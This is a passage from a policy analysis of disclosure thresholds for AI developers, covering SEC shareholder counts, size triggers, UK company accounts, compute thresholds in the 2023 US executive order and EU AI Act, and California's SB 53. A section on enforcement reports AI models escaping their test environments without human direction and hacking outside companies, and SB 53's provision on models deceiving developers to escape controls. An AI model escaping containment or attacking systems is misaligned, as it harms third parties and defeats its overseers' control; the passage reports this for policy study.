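The plan also had little support among Democrats. In April 2022 Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw mentioned it in a speech without endorsing it and asked academics for their views. Lee left the SEC that year. The item was still on the agenda in January 2023 (Lynn, *How Would the SEC Revisit the Definition of Securities Held of Record?*, 2023), but the SEC never published a draft rule. Paul Atkins became chair in April 2025 and withdrew the item in his first agenda, released that September (Gunderson Dettmer, *'A New Day at the SEC'*, 2025).

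Companies would probably have changed their behaviour if the plan had been adopted. The law firm K&L Gates expected some to accept only the investors who could invest the most (K&L Gates' *SEC Evaluates Changes to its Investor Counting Rules*). Carta, which sells services to private companies and so has an interest in the matter, objects that this would shut out less wealthy people, who often invest through pooled vehicles (Carta's *The trigger that pushes private companies public*). The objection is fair. The broadest look-through would also give odd results, because a mutual fund with a few thousand investors could put a company over the limit by buying one share.

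### Whether the SEC could change the count alone

Section 12(g) lets the SEC define "held of record" as it considers "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors in ...". Most of the legal dispute is about how far the words about circumvention limit the SEC.

Lee called the SEC's authority to look through to beneficial owners "clear", and George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, called it "beyond question". Langevoort and Thompson wrote more cautiously that the SEC could "presumably" count beneficial owners whom a company knows or can reasonably identify. Marc Steinberg, a securities law professor quoted in NVCA's *SEC Could Pull More 'Unicorns' Into Public Reporting Regime*, said that nothing obliges the SEC to count by street name.

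Platt's *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* makes the main opposing case. Platt counted over 80 uses of the public-interest wording across the Exchange Act, and Congress attached the words about circumvention only in Section 12(g). Platt argues that those words must add something, so the SEC cannot justify a new count merely by saying that more companies ought to report. This is Platt's best argument, and Lee's side has no good answer to it.

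His second argument from the text is weaker. Other parts of the act refer to "beneficial owners", so he infers that Congress chose "of record" deliberately and that the SEC may not define it to mean beneficial ownership. The choice probably was deliberate, but Congress also gave the SEC power to define the term, and that power would be of little use if the SEC had to keep the ordinary meaning.

Even if a new count must prevent circumvention, it is unclear how much the SEC would have to prove. Its own rule requires a look-through only when a form of holding serves "primarily" to avoid the reporting provisions. In *Tankersley v. Albright* (1975), a federal appeals court decided that a trust holding shares for a company's employees did not meet this test, because it also encouraged staff to work hard and stay with the company. Platt would apply a similar standard to any new rule, and the SEC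 would then struggle to show that SPVs in general exist mainly to avoid reporting. However, the word "primarily" comes from the SEC's rule, not the statute, so the SEC could probably adopt a lower standard if it explained why.

The SEC has also looked through a registered holder without finding that it was used to evade Section 12(g). It counts each account at the depository Cede & Co. separately. Platt accepts that this practice conflicts with his two strictest readings of the law. He reconciles it with a third, under which the SEC may look through one registered holder only to reach another, such as a bank or broker.

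The history from before 1964 favours a middle position, in which companies count the beneficial owners they can easily identify. Earlier bills would have counted beneficial owners, because they exempted only companies whose shares were "held directly or indirectly" by fewer than 300 people. In 1963 the SEC told Congress that it had switched to holders of record because companies could not readily find out how many people held shares through brokers and banks. Platt treats the change as a deliberate rejection of beneficial ownership, but the SEC's reason was practical and does not apply to owners whom a company can easily identify. The 1963 Special Study had assumed that "known beneficial holders" would count.

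Platt also relies on the four failed attempts to change the JOBS Act in 2011 and 2012. They are poor evidence that the SEC lacks the power to change how shareholders are counted, because each would have changed the count directly or told the SEC to change it, at least if a study supported doing so. Congress can refuse to require a change without forbidding the SEC to make it. Even David Schweikert, who sponsored the rival amendment, agreed that the SEC could already act alone. The JOBS Act did not alter the SEC's power to define "held of record".

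A rule that counted the investors behind an SPV when the company knows who they are would have a reasonable chance in court. A rule that counted every pension fund's members would probably fail, because most funds have nothing to do with avoiding Section 12(g) and a company could not identify the members. Any such rule is legally riskier now than when Lee spoke. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, though it accepted that Congress may leave an agency to define a term. A court would now decide for itself how much the words about circumvention allow.

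### Value and revenue as triggers

A size trigger avoids the need to find the owners, but it needs an act of Congress. K&L Gates notes that the threshold is in the statute and that the SEC can change only the method of counting. Carta writes that the SEC could create additional triggers based on valuation, revenue or staff numbers, but it names no legal basis. The SEC's power to define "held of record" and "total assets" does not obviously cover a test that uses neither term.

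Renee Jones proposed an early version in a 2017 article, four years before she joined the SEC's staff. She would have required disclosure from any company with more than 100 beneficial owners and a market value above $35 million. That value is very low, about a thirtieth of the $1 billion at which a startup is called a unicorn. But Jones exempted companies that strictly limit transfers of their shares. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted transfers, so both might have escaped the duty at valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars. The exemption makes sense for a rule meant only to protect people who trade the shares, but much less sense if regulators and customers need the accounts too.

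Senator Jack Reed, who had argued for counting beneficial owners in 2012, turned to company size ten years later. His bill, the *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2022), would have kept the shareholder test and added two others. A company would have had to register if it had either:

- a valuation above $700 million, leaving out shares held by affiliates such as controlling shareholders
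- revenue above $5 billion and at least 5,000 employees, including independent contractors

A company required to register because of its valuation would have had 18 months from the end of the fiscal year to do so, compared with 120 days under the shareholder test. It could have asked to stop once its valuation fell below $250 million, though the SEC could have refused.

Reed (2022) told the Senate that very large private companies had "incredible influence over our society and way of life", and that pension funds and employees needed to see these companies' accounts. He also cited an SEC estimate that 89 percent of public companies could "go dark tomorrow" under the 2,000-holder limit. A company that already reports could not stop that quickly, because it normally has to leave its exchange and fall below 300 holders first. But the estimate does show how few public companies would have to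 report if the record count were the only one of the three reporting triggers.

The $700 million test is close to one the SEC already uses, under which a listed company with that much stock held by outsiders can enter the top category of filer. A private company has no market price, and the bill left the SEC to decide whether to rely on private share sales, certified accounts or a minimum period of trading. The method would hardly have mattered for a company the size of OpenAI, which investors valued at $157 billion in October 2024. If its fiscal year follows the calendar year, OpenAI would have had to register by the end of June 2026 at the latest.

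The revenue test departs further from the 1964 law, because it would apply even to a company with no outside investors. MFDF's *Senators Introduce Legislation Requiring Large Private Entities to Register with the SEC* (2022) warned fund managers that the bill would probably cover Fidelity and Vanguard. The employee condition suits manufacturers and retailers better than AI developers, which can earn billions of dollars with a fairly small staff.

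Carta argues that size triggers would force companies to list too early, raise the cost of capital and encourage companies just below the threshold to sell to larger competitors. It also says that investors would see their returns as capped at the threshold. That last claim is wrong, because a company can keep growing after it starts to report. The risk of early sales is more serious at Jones's $35 million threshold than at Reed's $700 million, where fewer competitors could afford to buy. LegiScan's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022) records that the bill had a committee hearing in December 2022 and then died, so none of these predictions were tested.

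### Moini's case for AI developers

In May 2026 Dorna Moini, a lawyer who founded the legal software company Gavel, applied the idea to AI (Dorna Moini, *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*). She thinks the country is fine without accounts from most big private companies, and names Cargill, Koch and Mars as examples. Reed's revenue test would probably have covered all three. Moini wants additional triggers because other businesses have quickly come to depend on frontier AI developers. She writes that more than a million organisations run on OpenAI's technology, and that an outage of about 12 hours in June 2025 broke customer service tools built on its models.

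An annual report would not have prevented that outage. Her argument is stronger when applied to a supplier's finances. A hospital or bank that builds its systems around one company's models has good reason to ask whether that company can pay its bills, but a private company's customers usually cannot find out.

Moini would use the existing forms, the 10-K and 10-Q, and would not require companies to list their shares. She writes, "This is not a safety regime, an alignment mandate, or a licensing scheme," and considers securities law the wrong tool for all three. The SpaceX and Anthropic filings support her view, as they lack detail on safety tests.

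Her claim that the change needs no new statute is probably wrong, for the same reason as Carta's. Part of her case is also out of date, because the accounts of Anthropic and xAI's owner are now public. OpenAI is the only independent developer she names that still keeps its accounts private. She also lists Meta's AI division, but a size trigger would add nothing there. Meta already reports to the SEC, and outsiders lack only separate accounts for its AI work.

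### Full accounts from private companies in the United Kingdom

British law gets closer to providing those separate accounts. Almost every limited company in the UK has to file annual accounts at Companies House, a public register that anyone can search for free. A small company can leave out its profit and loss account, but a larger private company must generally file full, audited accounts within nine months of its year-end.

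For financial years that began on or after April 6, 2025, a company counts as small if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, a balance sheet total of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. A company normally gains or loses small status only after meeting or failing this test two years in a row. Using three measures makes the test harder to avoid by adjusting one of them, and the two-year rule stops companies from moving in and out of the duty each year. The number of shareholders is not part of the test. Companies whose owners accept unlimited liability for their debts are mostly exempt from publishing accounts, since publication is in effect a condition of limited liability.

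Google DeepMind is an example of how much a company can disclose under a rule that doesn't count shareholders. Google bought the London AI company in 2014, so DeepMind has no outside shareholders and would never reach any limit based on holders. For years Google's parent, Alphabet, grouped DeepMind with unrelated businesses in its American filings. But DeepMind's British company filed its own accounts, which showed losses of £470 million on revenue of £103 million in 2018 and £477 million on revenue of £266 million in 2019. The 2019 accounts also disclosed that another Alphabet company had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2020 revenue tripled to £826 million and DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million.

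Journalists used these figures for years as rare public evidence of what a leading AI laboratory cost to run. DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so its reported profit depended largely on what the group chose to pay it. The accounts did not show how much computing a particular model had used or how DeepMind had tested it. The British rule also applies to each company separately, so an American developer's London subsidiary files accounts for its own business and not for the whole group.

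Large private companies in the UK publish accounts and stay private, which weakens Carta's warning that a size trigger forces companies onto the stock market too early. It does so only partly, because British accounts are annual and much less demanding than SEC reports.

### The SEC's proposals of 2026

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to reduce what most public companies report. One proposal would merge the SEC's overlapping filer categories. The largest established companies would keep the full reporting duties, and nearly all others would have lighter ones. Georgiev (2026) analysed this proposal in a comment letter that July. About 81 percent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would have the lighter duties. They could leave risk factors out of their periodic reports, say less about executives' pay, and skip the outside audit of internal controls that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act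 introduced. Around 1,600 companies that now pay for that audit would no longer be required to have it.

The SEC wants more companies to list. Commissioner Mark Uyeda argued in March that reforms after the Enron scandal had made an IPO less a way to raise capital and more a "liquidity event for insiders and early stage investors" (Uyeda (2026), *Investor Choice and the Limits of SEC Regulation*). The entry in the SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2025) that led to the proposal also mentioned reducing compliance burdens. Uyeda's description does not fit the year's two big AI listings, which mainly raised new capital.

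Georgiev supports simpler categories but calls the evidence that lower costs would bring more listings "mixed at best". The small effect that Ewens and colleagues estimated is consistent with that assessment. The SEC notes that companies still subject to full duties would make up the vast majority of the market's value. Georgiev replies that share of market value is the wrong measure, because the law requires disclosure for each company rather than for the market as a whole.

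Georgiev also doubts that Congress gave the SEC authority for so large a change, though he had no such doubts about the look-through. The commissioners who opposed the look-through had warned that it might defy Congress. Georgiev's positions are consistent because the two plans rest on different provisions, but both sides seem to read the SEC's powers more narrowly when they dislike the result.

His strongest objection is that a company, whatever its size, could not enter the top category until it had been reporting for 60 months. GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric, has about 75,000 employees and $144 billion of stock held by outside investors. It would move to the lighter duties because it has reported separately for less than 60 months.

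The same test would cover a newly listed AI developer. SpaceX and Anthropic are too big for the current concessions to "emerging growth companies", which generally must have annual revenue below $1.235 billion. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was 15 times that. If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, both companies would qualify for lighter duties until at least the second half of 2031. If the SEC also keeps judging a company's category at the end of each fiscal year, and both companies use the calendar year, their first annual reports with full disclosure would cover 2031 and come out in 2032. OpenAI's five years would start when it lists.

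The companies' annual accounts would still need an audit, so the public would still see revenue, losses and large commitments. The loss of risk factors matters more for AI than for most industries. Anthropic put its warning about catastrophic and existential risks in the risk factors section of its S-1, and under the proposal it would not have to repeat or update the warning in its annual reports. It might well do so anyway to protect itself against lawsuits.

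The SEC is also making private investment easier. On September 30 it proposed an exam that would let any adult who passes become an accredited investor for ten years (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*). The exam would have about 75 multiple-choice questions and cost around $100. The House also voted 302 to 123 to pass the INVEST Act, which would loosen a range of rules on raising capital, and the bill went to a Senate committee (Congressional Research Service, *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*).

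The exam would change how Section 12(g) applies without amending its text. Investors who passed would count only toward the general limit of 2,000 holders, not the limit of 500 non-accredited holders, so a company could take on about four times as many small investors before it had to publish its accounts.

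## Compute thresholds: the US executive order of 2023 and the EU AI Act

Section 12(g) counts shareholders, and Senator Reed's bill would have added tests of value, revenue and staff. The first governments to require reports from AI developers instead chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations and lasted less than fifteen months. The EU's AI Act set it at 10^25, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

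### Why regulators measure training compute

Officials mostly want to know whether a model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supports compute thresholds but accepts that a rule based on capabilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Before training starts, they already know roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve and pay for the chips.

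Compute can stand in for capability because models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls these scaling laws the bedrock of the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds practical reasons. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of hardware and electricity. Governments can restrict access to the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to see or count.

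Developers can estimate the total with a short formula. A language model contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

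6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model would be well over the EU threshold, but it would need almost three times as much training to reach the American one.

As with Google's revenue, the total depends on the counting method. The US Commerce Department specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, because counting the pair as one would halve a developer's total. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are included in the formula. Outsiders who don't know the number of parameters or tokens can make a rougher estimate from the number of chips, their speed, the training time and the share of capacity in use.

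### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Secretary was to define the exact technical conditions. Until then, the duty applied to:

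- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network connections above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a fairly small specialised model could still help someone design a pathogen. A cluster at the reporting threshold would perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold for a training run, in under twelve days at its theoretical maximum, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of capacity. The government could therefore learn who was able to carry out a reportable training run before the run began.

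Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy) and how they protected those weights. Their reports also had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and any steps the company had taken in response. Owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had. These reports went to the Commerce Department in confidence, whereas anyone can read a company's SEC filings.

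The order rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so the administration did not need a new law from Congress. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that the order stretched the act beyond its purpose, because earlier presidents had used it for tangible problems of production and supply. This criticism has some force against a permanent system of safety reporting. But the act expressly lets the president require reports for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, so collecting information was easier to defend than most other uses of the act would have been.

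In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the bureau by the next of four fixed dates if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or expected to acquire a large cluster, within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Once its reportable activity ended, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The bureau also wanted to count clusters spread across several data centres, which the order had left out, and to raise the network speed in its definition of a large cluster to 300 gigabits per second.

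Unlike Section 12(g), which depends on the number of shareholders at the last year-end, the Commerce rule would have applied to a company's plans, so officials could have learned about a model before it existed. The rule would also have applied whether or not the company meant to release the model.

Little is known about the reports that companies made. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It later wrote that it had collected information through the survey, but it did not name the companies or say how many there were. In the September proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide for an agency that already had survey answers, though the bureau may have been deliberately vague to protect the companies' confidentiality.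 Pistillo and Villalobos found no publicly known model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, so any reports about general models that large probably concerned plans or unreleased work.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before Commerce had issued a final rule. The duty to report ended just as released models began to cross its main threshold of 10^26 operations. By April, two public models were above it, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

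Trump's order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dates from June 2, 2026 and relies on cooperation. Defense One (2026) reported that it encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline. The order also forbids federal agencies to require licences or advance approval. The 10^26 figure remains in American law mainly through state laws, which combine it with other tests.

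### The AI Act's presumption at 10^25

The EU put its threshold in legislation, which is much harder to undo than an executive order. The AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and compute is the main way of identifying those models.

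Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the category after weighing criteria that include its number of users.

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but must show that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the argument fails, the extra duties apply. A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The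 Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

The procedure is more flexible than a shareholder count. A company with 2,000 holders of record cannot avoid registering by arguing that its investors need no protection, and the SEC cannot require a company with 1,500 holders to register because it seems important. However, this flexibility means the European Commission has to judge technical arguments from companies that know far more about their models than it does.

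The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The version of the Act in force at the end of July 2026 still set it at 10^25 and had no formula for adjusting it.

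According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Incident reports go to the authorities, so the public learns less from them than from a securities filing, but the reports cover subjects much closer to what AI regulators want to know.

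These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could only talk to providers informally. It could compel them from August 2, 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and a company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 staff.

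Sources disagree about whether the office can keep a model off the European market. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) lists this among the office's powers, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it has no such power. Article 93 of the Act does let the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell's further claim that the office's strongest weapon is ultimately a fine is better supported, because a fine is also the penalty for refusing such a request.

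### The first test of enforcement

The first test came from accidents during model evaluations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, European Commission officials said both developers had told them about the incidents before making them public.

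In its first formal step, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by late August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

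People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies.

The legal argument is about when the duties begin, since nobody seriously doubts that leading models from these companies exceed 10^25 operations. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests.

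The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover a model that escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that an experimental agent operating in the real world cannot fall into a "regulatory black hole".

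Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the Act and the exception for real-world testing, though a court could hesitate to call an accidental escape a "test" in real conditions. The duty to notify once it is known that a model will meet the condition also suggests that lawmakers expected the Commission to hear about some models before release. But a model that is still only a research project may not meet the legal definition of a "general-purpose AI model", in which case no duty to notify would arise. The Commission might do better to argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure.

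### How many models will pass the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about four to five times a year over the past decade, according to Kumar and Manning. At that rate, it takes roughly a year and a half for the largest training runs to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the European and American thresholds.

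Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table lists their results alongside earlier counts, the first from Pistillo and Villalobos.

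| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90 percent range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models the EU regulates may differ from these forecasts. Some of the models will never be offered in Europe, while others may come under the Act because another company has modified them. The database behind the forecast also omits many lesser-known models, so the totals could be too low. One company can release many models, so the number of companies reporting would grow more slowly than the number of models.

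Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would only halve the median forecast for 2028. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold tied to the largest training run so far, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of it. Under that rule, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A small agency could plan for that number, and nobody would have to keep amending the law.

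A moving threshold also has drawbacks. A developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its largest competitor had used, which is often secret. Nor does a model become safer because someone else trains a bigger one. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so when the largest run reaches 10^28. A moving threshold makes more sense if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has seen before.

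The AI Act mixes the two aims. Its definition of high-impact capabilities, also given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises over time. The 10^25 threshold, above which a model is presumed to have such capabilities, stays fixed unless the Commission raises it. If it stays fixed, more and more models will exceed it without being close to the most advanced, and their providers will have better grounds for contesting the classification.

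### What training compute fails to count

A compute threshold set too low covers models that do not matter. A threshold can also miss capable models, because a developer can make such a model with less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways of doing this and estimated their effects from published experiments. The estimates are rough because the experiments were not designed to measure those effects.

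| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2 percent better performance once the extra compute reaches 14.4 percent of the original |
| Distillation and other reuse | Uses an existing model to train a new one | Up to 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and trains it further | 20 to 76 percent less training compute |
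| Reasoning at run time | Lets the model compute for longer before it answers | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer |

The gap around fine-tuning is the easiest to close. The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the compute threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting it when it uses more than 15 percent of the compute used in the original training. The AI Act already refers to "cumulative" compute, which makes it harder to leave out later stages of training.

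Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's outputs, is harder to deal with. A developer could use 2 × 10^24 operations to make a model as capable as one that would otherwise need 2 × 10^25, and so stay below the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators allow for up to a tenfold saving in compute when they assess such a model. Regulators would need to know which model it had learned from, and the developer may want to hide this, especially if that model belongs to a competitor.

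Reasoning at run time could undermine the measure most. By these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if it computed for long enough before each answer. Every question would need this extra computation, so serving millions of people this way would be expensive. The expense would matter much less to someone who needed only a few good answers, such as a criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software. Adding run-time compute to the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, is awkward because the amount depends on how people use the model after training.

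A developer could train a model with an enormous amount of compute and use it internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before outsiders knew about it. The Commerce proposal would have covered such a model because its trigger was the training run. Under the AI Act, the model's status depends on the unsettled argument about research and market placement.

Compute thresholds also depend on accurate reporting. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs. Cloud providers' billing records offer a partial check because they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover a developer's own data centres or show the total when a developer splits a run among several providers. Chips that keep a tamper-proof count of their operations would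 be better evidence, but Ansari finds that they still need years of research and development.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the measure as simple but imprecise, and they propose ways to improve it. Belfield sees it as a filter for choosing which models officials should examine, and tests can then show how dangerous those models are. Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter if it catches the most powerful models early. He also expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it applies to only a few developers that can easily bear the cost of complying, though the EU has not yet raised its own.

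Belfield's main assumption, which he stated openly in September 2024, was that progress would continue to depend heavily on more compute. He accepted that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could weaken the case. Cheaper methods have since become more important, but the largest developers have kept buying computing power. SpaceX's spending on its AI segment, for example, gives little sign that the company is trying to stay under a compute threshold.

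The loopholes therefore matter less for the biggest developers, whose main models will pass 10^25 anyway, than for companies slightly behind them. Such a company could distil a capable model from someone else's without ever doing a reportable training run. The Commission could still designate that model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model exists and what it can do.

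## Revenue and spending thresholds: California, New York and proposals to regulate by company

The federal government dropped the threshold of 10^26 operations from its rules in January 2025, but California and New York have since written it into state law. Both states added a test of yearly revenue, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. Some proposals drop compute altogether and would regulate any company that spends enough on AI research.

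### The California report on choosing a threshold

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. It lists four kinds of thing that a threshold could measure:

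- the developer, for example its number of employees
- the cost of building the model, which includes training compute
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of hacking ability
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue makes sense as a threshold if the aim is to spare start-ups, and test results make more sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. They then advise asking when a metric becomes available, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer learns how many users a model has only after release, which is too late for a duty about training data. Without outside checks, a company that decides for itself whether a rule applies may exempt itself. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that had this problem.

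It therefore advises against using compute alone, though compute may work as an easy first filter. It also warns against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, had built a very influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees for their importance. A headcount test could miss all of them and cover a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI. Test results and user numbers fit the purpose of a safety law better, but experts disagree about which tests to trust, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who uses it.

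Legislators should also make it possible to replace the measure itself, not only the number. Congress has never done this with the shareholder count.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies or people that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

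Combining a revenue test with a test of model size avoids many of the problems with generic measures, because a bank with very high revenue has no duties unless it also trains a very large model.

| What the developer must provide | Which developers | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
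| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| Safety framework | Large only | The public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days |
| Summary of a new model's risk assessments and their results | Large only | The public | By release |
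| Summary of risks from using models internally | Large only | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

SB 53's main requirement is a safety framework in which a company explains how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights, when it uses outside evaluators and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, but it legally requires a company to follow its own framework.

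The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds require a death or injury, or an actual catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would count only if they fit that exception, and it is doubtful that they all do. CalMatters (2025) reports a different criticism, that the law's definition of catastrophe leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination.

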